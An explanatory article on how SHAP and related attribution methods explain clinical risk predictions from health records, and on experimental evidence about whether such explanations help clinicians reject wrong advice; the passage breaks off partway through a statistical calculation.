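# How clinicians use SHAP-style explanations of risk predictions from health records

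## How a risk score is computed and explained

A clinical prediction model is a program that uses a patient's electronic health record to estimate how likely the patient is to develop a condition or suffer an event. Hospitals use these models to catch sepsis (a runaway response to infection that damages the patient's own organs) early, to identify patients who are about to get worse, to estimate who will soon be readmitted, and to suggest treatments. The model's output is called a *risk score*. The most accurate models often combine many variables in ways too complex for a person to follow, so developers tend to add an explanation showing which variables raised or lowered a particular patient's score. The most common method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Physicians and nurses read or skip these explanations when making decisions about patients, and a body of research examines how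 they use them.

### From the record to a score

The model treats the health record as a table. Each row is one patient or one hospital stay, and each column holds one variable, such as blood pressure, respiratory rate, lactate (a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), age, diagnosis codes or the number of earlier admissions. Developers give a learning algorithm thousands of past rows along with each patient's outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its scores fit those outcomes. The model is usually a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether lactate is above 2 or whether the patient is over 75, and the contributions of all the trees add up to the score. *Clinical XAI* (Mesinovic and Zhu, 2026), a tutorial on explainable AI in clinical prediction, reviewed 97 studies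 and found that SHAP with tree collections was the most popular method for tabular records. Only a minority of the papers reviewed reported any validation that involved clinicians.

*Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* (Duckworth, Burns and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from University Hospital Southampton that predicts, when a patient is admitted, which of four levels of support the patient will need after discharge. It uses ordinary information such as age, means of arrival, route of admission, main complaint, and the history of earlier stays and discharges, but no free text from the notes. The researchers trained it on 29,084 hospital stays and tested it on patients who were not in the training data. They also point out that no such model has access to what a clinician learns by looking at the patient or talking to the family, which is a good reason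 for a clinician to overrule one.

The meaning of a risk score depends on its use. A sepsis model estimates the probability that the patient has sepsis or will soon develop it. A high score prompts staff to look for an infection and consider antibiotics, and in some hospitals it sets off an alert. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized at least one AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, the subject of *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026). A deterioration model estimates the chance of events such as cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death in the coming hours, and a nurse may respond by checking the patient more often or calling a rapid-response team. A readmission model estimates the chance of an unplanned return, typically within 30 days, and its natural users are the people planning the discharge.

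Models for treatment choice go a step further and produce a *recommendation*, which is an action or conclusion the system advises. A doctor given only a sepsis score of 0.40 must still decide what to do about it. The AI Clinician, trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested it on intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. In psychiatry, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, showed prescribers a ranked list of five antidepressants, each with a predicted chance that the patient would still be taking it after three months.

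### How the Shapley value divides a prediction

An *attribution* is an explanation that gives each input variable a number for its share in one prediction. SHAP takes its rule for the shares from game theory. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint gain among players who contribute unequally and whose contributions depend on who else is playing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the rule to machine learning, with the variables as the players and the prediction as the thing to divide.

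Suppose a sepsis model estimates a patient's risk at 0.10 without lactate or respiratory rate, 0.20 with lactate only, 0.15 with respiratory rate only, and 0.40 with both. Together the two values raise the risk by 0.30, but how much lactate contributes depends on the order in which they are added. Lactate adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes after respiratory rate. Shapley's method averages each variable's contribution over every possible order.

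| Order of arrival | Lactate adds | Respiratory rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then respiratory rate | 0.10 (from 0.10 to 0.20) | 0.20 (from 0.20 to 0.40) |
| Respiratory rate, then lactate | 0.25 (from 0.15 to 0.40) | 0.05 (from 0.10 to 0.15) |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.125 |

Lactate's share of the 0.30 rise in risk is 0.175, and respiratory rate's is 0.125. These shares are the two variables' *SHAP values* for this patient. Alone, lactate would raise the risk by 0.10 and respiratory rate by 0.05. The remaining 0.15 appears only when both are present, and the rule splits it evenly, 0.075 to each. So 0.075 of lactate's 0.175 is there because the patient is also breathing fast.

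Lundberg and Lee give the general formula as follows:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f_S(x_S)\bigr)$$

Here *F* is the set of all the variables, *i* is the one whose share we want, and *S* is any group of the others, including the empty group. The term *f*<sub>S</sub>(*x*<sub>S</sub>) is the prediction from the variables in *S* alone, so the large bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all orders of the variables in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two variables there are two orders, so each group has a weight of one half and lactate's share is ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.175, as in the table. With three variables there are six orders. The empty group and the group of both others have a weight of one third each,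 and the two groups of one have a weight of one sixth each.

The formula requires predictions based on only some of the variables, but most models need a value in every column. Lundberg and Lee define such a prediction as the average prediction over the values that the missing variables might take, given the ones that are present. A common shortcut fills the gaps with values from a set of comparison patients and averages the resulting predictions, which in effect treats the variables as independent of one another. When every variable is missing, the result is the average prediction, called the *reference value*, which is 0.10 in the example. A patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between the reference value and the patient's own score. They therefore compare the patient with the average of some group of patients, who need not be healthy, and the choice of group changes the values.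 Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions of every kind depend on this choice.

For a linear model with independent variables, the SHAP value of a variable is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. If the score rises by 0.04 for each unit of lactate, and the average patient has a lactate of 1.5, then a patient with a lactate of 4 gets a SHAP value of 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.10, and a patient with a lactate of 1 gets −0.02. A negative SHAP value means only that the variable lowered the score.

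Lundberg and Lee prove that this rule is the only additive way of dividing up a prediction that has three properties. The reference value and the shares must add up exactly to the score (0.10 + 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.40). A variable that is absent must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before, whichever other variables are included, its share must not fall. Computing the shares exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables make more than a million groups. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the shares for any model from a limited number of groups. Duckworth and colleagues used a faster method for decision trees.

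### LIME and Integrated Gradients

LIME is one of two other attribution methods that appear often in the same literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it a year before SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of one patient's data, runs each through the model, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the real patient. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, so the coefficients need not add up to the score, but Lundberg and Lee showed that the same procedure returns SHAP values with one particular set of weights.

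*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, a method suited to neural networks. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a reference input to the patient's actual values, and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each input along the way. As with SHAP, the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the predictions for the reference input and the patient. The method needs a model whose output changes smoothly, so it doesn't suit collections of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. The two methods can also disagree about the same prediction. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and these go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the whole change, while the Shapley rule credits each input with half.

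### What appears on the screen

A clinician sees a chart or list instead of this arithmetic. The simplest display is a bar chart with one horizontal bar for each variable, the longest at the top, and different colours for variables that raise the score and those that lower it. A waterfall plot places the same bars end to end, starting at the reference value and finishing at the patient's score. In the example, lactate moves the score from 0.10 to 0.275, and respiratory rate then moves it to 0.40. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* used waterfall plots to show which eating habits influenced its model's predictions. The third common form is a list of the top factors, often without numbers. Jacobs and colleagues highlighted four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation.

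A short list of variables leaves out the size of each one's contribution, and a display of only the top few variables does not add up to the score unless a final bar combines the rest. Software for tree models often computes SHAP values in log-odds, the scale on which the model sums its trees' outputs, so a bar marked 0.8 does not mean 80 percentage points. Several of the cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* found a SHAP chart's axis labels and units unclear until someone explained them, and then mostly called the chart intuitive.

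A chart of attributions also differs from the reason a colleague might give, such as that the patient sleeps badly and a sedating drug therefore makes sense. This kind of reason, written in medical terms, is a *clinical explanation*. Jacobs and colleagues included something close to it in their experiment, in the form of short prescribing rules that two psychopharmacologists wrote.

### What the display is for

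The hope behind all these displays is that clinicians who see the reasons for a prediction will accept good advice and reject bad advice. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation shows sneezing and headache in green, as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue in red, as evidence against it. A doctor already knows what flu looks like and can judge whether these reasons are sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis, so a model that used it could do very well in testing and then fail in practice. This fault would be hard to notice from the predictions alone, but easy to notice if the explanation listed the ID number among the reasons. Ten years later, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, similarly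 says that SHAP and LIME allow clinicians to detect implausible model behaviour.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) checked one system's treatment advice against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Overall the advice improved on the decisions of the patients' own providers, but it was significantly worse in complex cases. Clinicians therefore have reason to want a filter that helps them reject poor advice in complex cases while keeping the gains elsewhere.

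Clinicians occasionally use an explanation as its designers intended. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of AI treatment advice, one participant looked at a chart of contributing factors and asked why a low blood urea nitrogen (a test that reflects kidney function and hydration) should favour fluids over vasopressors. The participant found no good answer and went against the AI. Whether that was the right decision depends on whether the advice was wrong, and a strange-looking factor does not prove that it was, because the model may have picked up a real pattern that clinicians do not know.

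A more worrying case is a wrong prediction with a plausible explanation. Seizures raise lactate and can leave a person breathing fast, so a sepsis model may give a high score to a patient who has just had one. The chart beside the score will list lactate and respiratory rate, which a doctor expects to see in sepsis. Explanations help doctors reject bad predictions only if those predictions tend to come with implausible reasons, and this has to be tested by experiment. Nagendran and colleagues reviewed the clinical studies up to 2023 and concluded that they had not clearly shown that explanations protect doctors from poor advice.

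### Measuring the response

*Over-reliance* means following a wrong recommendation. To detect it, researchers need an agreed right answer, so they usually write the cases themselves. Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 clinicians a series of *vignettes*, which are written cases used in place of real patients. For each case, five experienced psychopharmacologists had scored 24 antidepressants as the worst choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice (1). In a third of the cases with a recommendation, the researchers put a drug with the lowest score at the top of the list. Experts disagree about the right dose of fluid for a given patient with sepsis, so Nagendran and colleagues measured how far the doctors' doses moved, without grading the result.

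When the decision is a number, a standard measure of such movement is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person covers after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final choice − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor plans to give 2 units of blood, the system advises 4, and the doctor settles on 3, the weight given to the advice is (3 − 2) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.5. Staying at 2 would give a weight of 0, and going to 4 would give 1. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it gives values outside 0 to 1 when the doctor overshoots the advice, for example to 5 units, or moves away from it, for example to 1. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) had 32 physicians estimate the survival chances of critically ill patients.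 They left out the 72 of 1,888 cases in which the first estimate equalled the advice and capped the remaining weights at 0 and 1.

People outside medicine usually give advice less than half the weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights of 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. These averages are a rough benchmark for physicians, but they don't show how often people compromise. Someone who ignores the advice seven times out of ten and adopts it completely the other three has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) takes this point from earlier research and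 therefore recommends looking at the whole distribution of weights. The measure also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. In the example, the doctor who moved to 3 units relied too much on the system if 2 was the right amount, and too little if 4 was.

Suppose an experiment compares a *control condition*, in which clinicians decide without a recommendation, with a condition in which they see a recommendation and a SHAP chart. Any difference in their decisions could come entirely from the recommendation. To isolate the chart's effect, the experiment needs a third condition, the *recommendation alone*, in which clinicians see the same recommendation without the chart. The *explanation effect* is the difference in decisions between the explained recommendation and the recommendation alone.

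In the study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians in the control condition scored 0.357 on average against the experts' ratings. When they saw a wrong recommendation together with a list of contributing factors, they scored 0.262, a statistically significant drop of 0.095. Most of that drop came from the wrong recommendation, which lowered the score to 0.298 when shown alone. The explanation accounts for the remaining 0.036, and the 95% confidence intervals around the scores without and with the list (0.250 to 0.345 and 0.214 to 0.310) overlap for most of their length.

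Researchers also have to measure the effect separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. An effective explanation should make clinicians follow correct recommendations more often and incorrect ones less often, so the average change across both could be near zero. In the same experiment, the list of factors made practically no difference when the recommendation was correct (0.397 with it, 0.394 without). Jacobs and colleagues also tested a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation drew on the patient's diagnosis codes. If the placebo changes decisions as much as a real list of factors does, clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. When the recommendation was wrong, the placebo group scored 0.311, compared with 0.298 for the recommendation alone, a difference well within the noise.

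## What an attribution can and cannot say about a patient

The SHAP calculation uses only the model and the patient's data, not the true diagnosis, so the values add up to the score whether it is right or wrong. A doctor can catch an error from the explanation only if something in it looks odd.

### Errors that a chart can expose

An attribution can sometimes help a clinician spot an error. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review, describes a high-risk patient whom a model scored as low-risk. LIME showed that the model gave too much weight to a normal resting ECG and too little to a raised NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. A cardiologist could recognise that mistake. A chart that prints the patient's values could also expose a typing error, since a lactate of 40 entered instead of 4.0 would probably appear at the top of the list.

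In both cases, the error involves a variable on the chart that a clinician knows enough to find strange. Nothing looked strange on the seizure patient's chart, and nothing would on the chart of a patient with asthma who has just started steroids. Steroids raise the white cell count without any infection, and asthma speeds up breathing, but if the model has no variable for steroids, the chart won't show that this information is missing. Doctors also can't easily spot a sensible variable with the wrong weight, because they have no prior expectation of whether lactate should get 0.175 or 0.08.

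Dismissing every score that has an odd factor can also do harm. Suppose 70 of 100 sepsis alerts are false, and an odd factor appears on one in ten of the false alerts and one in ten of the true ones. A doctor who dismisses every alert with an odd factor would get rid of seven false alarms but miss three cases of sepsis. Dismissing ten alerts at random would do as well on average.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person check the answer. When a program draws a path through a maze, for example, anyone can trace it much faster than they could find it. A list of influential variables describes how the program reached its answer but doesn't make the answer easier to check. Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies, only one of them medical (sepsis treatment), and judged that the explanations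 allowed checking in five. Only in those five did explanations clearly help people and program together do better than either alone. This is weak evidence about medicine, because they did the sorting themselves when they already had the studies' results, and the five tasks were mazes, trivia and reading questions. Still, it's hard to think what explanation would let a clinician check a sepsis score in this way, when the diagnosis may become clear only days later. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) similarly argues that clinicians verify a prediction with a clinical explanation, which a ranked list doesn't supply, however exact it is.

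### Causes and treatment targets

Suppose a temperature of 39.5 °C adds 0.08 to a patient's sepsis score. Paracetamol lowers the temperature, and the score with it, but doesn't treat the infection. The SHAP value for temperature reflects a pattern in past records, where feverish patients more often had sepsis, and doesn't show what treating the fever would do.

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, warn that a variable may have a high SHAP value because it is a proxy for something the model was not given. In one of their examples, a patient has a risk of 15% against an average of 10%, with age adding 2 points, blood pressure adding 4 and current medications subtracting 1. The drugs may be protecting the patient, or people who take them may see a doctor more often. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) explains that attributions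 for an outcome prediction answer a prognostic question, which is what variables drive the predicted risk. A doctor choosing a treatment needs an estimate of what the treatment would change, which requires a different kind of model.

A bar doesn't even measure how far the score would move if its feature were removed. In the running example, removing lactate lowers the score by 0.25, from 0.40 to 0.15, but lactate's bar is only 0.175 long because SHAP assigns half of the joint effect of lactate and respiratory rate to respiratory rate.

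The mismatch can be total. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small model in which the only variable that matters to a prediction gets a SHAP value of 0. With clinical labels, and with the numbers rescaled to look like risks, their example becomes this:

| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Immunosuppressed | 0.40 | 0.40 |
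| Not immunosuppressed | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the reference value is 0.35. An immunosuppressed patient with a fever scores 0.40 and would score the same without the fever, so immunosuppression alone determines the score. But adding immunosuppression first raises the prediction from 0.35 to 0.40, while adding it after fever lowers the prediction from 0.45 to 0.40. These changes average to zero, so SHAP attributes the entire 0.05 increase over the reference value to fever.

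The zero is calculated correctly. Immunosuppression raises this patient's score compared with patients in general and lowers it compared with other feverish patients, and the two effects cancel out. But a doctor looking at the chart would wrongly think the model had ignored the immunosuppression. Létoffé and colleagues treat this as a flaw in how SHAP assigns values to groups of variables, and they propose a different rule. The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often real hospital models behave like this, though interactions of the same general kind are the reason hospitals use complex models.

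### The 43-year-old patient

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a model to predict chronic heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor will naturally assume that similar patients get similar values. In one plot they do, and most patients of about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1. In another, the patient's 50 nearest neighbours have values on both sides of zero, even those of almost the same age. Age would then appear to lower the predicted risk for one patient and raise it for a very similar one.

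A plot of SHAP values for age across many patients shows only age's share of each patient's score, and the shares of other variables can change when age does. In an example from Günther and colleagues, exercise-induced angina had SHAP values from 0.3 to 0.5 among patients who had it, and age may account for part of that spread. The values for age climbed with age and reached zero at 53, so a doctor might conclude that a particular patient would be at higher predicted risk if older. But when Günther and colleagues varied only that patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell as age increased.

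The doctor's readings are safe if the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate contribution from each variable. Few complex models are additive overall, but some are roughly so for a small group of similar patients. Günther and colleagues propose that the supplier attach an *explanation card* to each explanation. For the heart patient, the card defines a group of similar patients, plots their SHAP values for age, and adds two dotted lines that mark the largest and smallest change in the prediction when age varies. The doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how the model treats age only if the band between the lines is narrow. This shifts the burden of interpretation to the supplier, who can run the checks, but it also gives the doctor several plots to read for a single prediction.

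Attributions can also change for reasons unrelated to the patient. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numeric inputs into bins. With three bins, the SHAP values for 120 cases shifted by a median of about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder the middle of the list, and some explanations changed considerably even though the prediction did not. With five or more bins, LIME's shift was no larger than the difference between two runs of LIME on the same case. The top of the ranking never changed, so a clinician who reads only the top three variables would have seen no difference. Attributions can also depend on how common the outcome is in the training data. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, a study of lung cancer prediction, LIME's ten highest-ranked variables differed more from those of a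 balanced model as cancer cases became rarer in the training data. This matters for hospital prediction, where outcomes are normally rare.

### Correlated variables and the reference value

Health records contain many variables that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose low blood pressure contributes 0.20 to a patient's sepsis score. An explanation of a model with one blood pressure variable shows this as a single bar, but if the model uses both systolic and mean arterial pressure, the 0.20 may be split between them.

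| Variable | SHAP value, one pressure variable | SHAP value, two pressure variables |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean arterial pressure | not in the model | 0.10 |
| Lactate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The score is the same, and blood pressure matters exactly as much as before but has dropped from the top of the list to the bottom. A display of only the top two factors would leave it out. A nurse who expects low blood pressure to be the main factor might distrust a good score.

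The credit may be split because the trees in the model use both variables, each some of the time, or because the model uses only systolic pressure and the SHAP calculation gives mean pressure a share anyway. If the calculation fills in missing variables with values that fit the known ones, knowing the mean pressure is nearly as good as knowing the systolic, and the two share the credit. If it uses values from random other patients, mean pressure gets no credit, but the model has to score impossible patients, such as one with a systolic pressure of 80 and a mean pressure of 95. Neither method is clearly right, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the choice substantially affects the attributions. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates from the data which variables influence which, then reduces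 the credit of those that are merely correlated with the outcome. Its attributions are only as reliable as the estimated causal links.

The reference value is another source of confusion. In the linear example, a lactate of 4 had an attribution of +0.10 against an average of 1.5, which might be the average on a general ward. In an intensive care unit with an average of 4.5, the same lactate in the same patient has an attribution of −0.02, so the bar changes colour.

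Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a model on 1,189 heart-disease records and explained its score for one randomly chosen patient. The SHAP values sum to −0.1915, which they describe as about 36% below the average patient's risk. This implies a reference value of about 0.53 and a score of about 0.34. A person with a one-in-three predicted chance of heart disease gets a chart that points mostly downwards because more than half of the people in the comparison had the disease. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that the "average" patient may not resemble a typical clinical case.

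### Variables that record what staff did

Much of a health record results from clinicians' decisions. A doctor orders a lactate test when a patient looks ill, so a model can learn that the order itself predicts sepsis, whatever the result. The explanation then lists "lactate ordered" among the factors that raise the score. To the doctor who ordered the test, this looks like independent evidence, but it reflects the doctor's own suspicion. The variable would stop being a useful predictor if the hospital started testing everyone on arrival.

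The best-known example of staff actions shaping a prediction concerns pneumonia. A model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to suffer complications, because hospitals treated them so aggressively. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, describe two readings of this case from the literature. The first is that it is the standard proof that clinicians need explanations, since a doctor who saw asthma listed as protective would object. The second is that the model correctly predicted risk under usual care, and that even a simple model would have found the danger of asthma if its data had included the treatments. Both readings are fair, because the score was accurate but using it to send patients with asthma home could have killed some of them. A clinician would notice asthma listed as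 protective because it is absurd, but could more easily miss the same kind of problem with "lactate ordered", which looks sensible.

### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. The interviewees counted it as disagreement when the top variables differed, or their order or direction of effect, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One simple measure of agreement is the proportion of variables that two top-five lists share, so three shared variables give 0.6. In a follow-up, 86% of the responses showed data scientists either settling such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to settle them.

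Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, if a linear model scores an 85-year-old patient with average lactate, SHAP gives lactate zero because it doesn't differ from the average, and ranks age first. LIME measures how steeply the score changes near the patient, so it ranks lactate first if a typical step in lactate moves the score more than a typical step in age. The doctor sees two rankings with no indication that they measure different things.

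Clinical datasets show everything from near-complete agreement to almost none:

- In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME agreed on the top three variables, which were the heart's pumping function, diabetes and age.
- In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods shared between one and four of their top five variables. Random forests, a type of tree collection, averaged 4.0 and logistic regression 2.5.
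- In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

The diabetes comparison included permutation importance, which shuffles one variable's values across the whole test set, so part of the disagreement there comes from comparing explanations of single patients with a summary of the whole model. Even when two methods give the same top three variables, that is evidence only about the model, which may still be wrong about the patient.

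SHAP covers several methods, which differ in how they fill in missing variables. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health, judging whether each case was a risk. They saw the model's score either alone or with a bar chart of the top four variables. No version reliably improved their accuracy, though three raised the odds of higher confidence by about half. Using zero as the reference for every variable, which in medicine would include a blood pressure of zero, made the charts markedly more confusing. The odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the model's score moved away from the truth. The standard technical measures of explanation quality didn't predict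 which versions people found clear. Only one dataset was medical and the professionals worked in fraud, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward, but they are evidence against the hope that a better formula will make these explanations improve decisions.

### Whether clinical AI needs explanations

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on this question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over the six years they covered. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that omitting explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine. Others argue that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with an unexplained score has no rational way to resolve the conflict, yet is responsible for the outcome. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct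 which factors were crucial to an output, but concedes that all current methods are somewhat unsatisfactory.

On the other side, the philosopher Alex London argues that medicine has always relied on things that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe lithium because trials show it works, and patients consent to it on the basis of its benefits and risks. Blackman and Veerapen mostly agree. They accept that the arguments against unexplained systems rule out those that act alone, but not those that a clinician consults. They also argue that a clinician with other information about the case can weigh an unexplained score against it, and that one without any couldn't judge the explanation anyway. This seems to overlook the clinician the explanation is meant for, who could not settle the case alone but knows enough to recognise that asthma does not protect against pneumonia.

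Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can equal the best model overall but never beat it. This limit doesn't affect SHAP, which developers add afterwards without changing the model. It does apply to models simple enough to read directly, which Rudin (2018) proposes using instead in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin responds that simple models are often about as accurate for structured data with meaningful variables, such as most of a health record. Rudin also argues that an after-the-fact explanation can't be fully faithful, since a fully faithful one would be the model itself. A doctor can also see what a readable model leaves out. For example, they could see that it has no variable for steroids and allow for them. A SHAP chart lists only variables that are in the model, and often only the top few.

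Interpretable models would remove much of the difficulty that interactions cause, and additive models would remove all of it. Neither kind would make an association causal or show which variables reflect staff decisions. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters, because a doctor can understand exactly how a model produced a score and still be unable to check the score against the patient.

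Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam wrote in 2021 of the "false hope" of current explanation methods in health care, criticizing their use for individual patients. Günther and colleagues quote them as saying that an explanation "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean". Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. But the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The two positions are compatible because an auditor can go through thousands of charts, notice that an ID number or a test order keeps turning up, and retrain the model without it, while a clinician has only one patient's chart and a few minutes.

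The ethical argument for explanations, that patients and doctors are owed reasons, would hold even if explanations never caught an error. The safety argument depends on their catching errors. Blackman and Veerapen doubt that argument, citing evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones and that the inaccurate ones can mislead them.

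## Experiments in which the recommendation could be wrong

To measure over-reliance, researchers need experiments with an agreed right answer and some wrong advice. Few experiments with health-record data have both. The most informative is the antidepressant study by Jacobs and colleagues, which on a quick reading suggests that explanations make clinicians more likely to follow bad advice.

### The antidepressant experiment

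Jacobs and colleagues recruited clinicians through social media over two days in August 2019 and gave each a $20 gift card. Of the 220 in the analysis, 195 worked in psychiatry and 18 in primary care, and about half had prescribed antidepressants for ten years or more. Each went through 17 online scenarios in random order. The scenarios were based on only five patients, all with depression that one SSRI (a common first type of antidepressant) had failed to help. Each patient also had one condition that was a reason to avoid certain drugs and one that was irrelevant to the choice. The researchers changed the patient's name and age each time they reused a patient.

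In the control condition, clinicians chose a drug without a recommendation in five scenarios, one for each patient. The other twelve scenarios came with a recommendation, which was wrong in four of them. Clinicians saw two correct recommendations and one wrong one in each of four forms: alone, with a placebo explanation, with a list of four factors from the patient's history, or with short prescribing rules. The researchers attributed every recommendation to a different model so that clinicians wouldn't form a general opinion of the system's accuracy.

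The wrong recommendations were fairly mild. The screen ranked five drugs, and the researchers replaced only the top one, leaving four reasonable choices below it. In one example, the screen recommended venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, although guidelines rate it as less suitable for such patients. The top drug always had a predicted 70 to 80% chance that the patient would still be taking it after three months, even when it was the wrong one. Other researchers tested much more serious errors by recommending unsafe doses to doctors in a simulated intensive-care ward.

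The researchers made up the recommendations and their scores and wrote the explanations by hand. Unlike a SHAP chart, these explanations listed factors without showing how much each one contributed. A list that a person writes from the patient's history is unlikely to contain anything absurd, so the experiment tests wrong advice with sensible-looking reasons. It can't show how often a computed chart would look odd enough to help clinicians notice that the advice is wrong.

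### What happened to the scores

Clinicians in the control condition scored 0.357 on average, which is below the 0.5 that the experts gave to a merely fair choice. Correct recommendations raised the score to 0.384, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wrong recommendations lowered it to 0.299, which was. The scores for each form of recommendation were as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
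|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| With a placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| With a list of factors | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| With prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four forms combined | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Clinicians lost more points by failing to follow correct recommendations than by over-relying on wrong ones. They scored 0.356 with recommendations, practically the same as without them, but would have scored 0.667 by always picking the top recommended drug. Correct recommendations raised their score by only 0.027, out of a possible 0.643.

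The low scores may also partly reflect the choice of experts. All five came from the northeastern United States, and a competent prescriber who trained elsewhere might reasonably disagree with them. This matters less for the effect of explanations, because the same experts' ratings apply with and without an explanation.

The list's explanation effect was +0.003 for correct recommendations and −0.036 for wrong ones. Jacobs and colleagues report a significant drop for wrong recommendations with the list, but they measured it from the control condition, and 0.059 of it came from the wrong recommendation itself.

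A wrong recommendation alone did not lower the score significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, but this doesn't show that the list was what lowered it. Two results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold and still be close to each other. Attributing the drop to the list would require knowing whether 0.298 and 0.262 differ reliably.

The main text of the article doesn't test this, but the published confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. Each of the two scores has a standard error of about 0.024. If the two sets of answers are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of

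√(0.024² + 0.024²) ≈ 0.034

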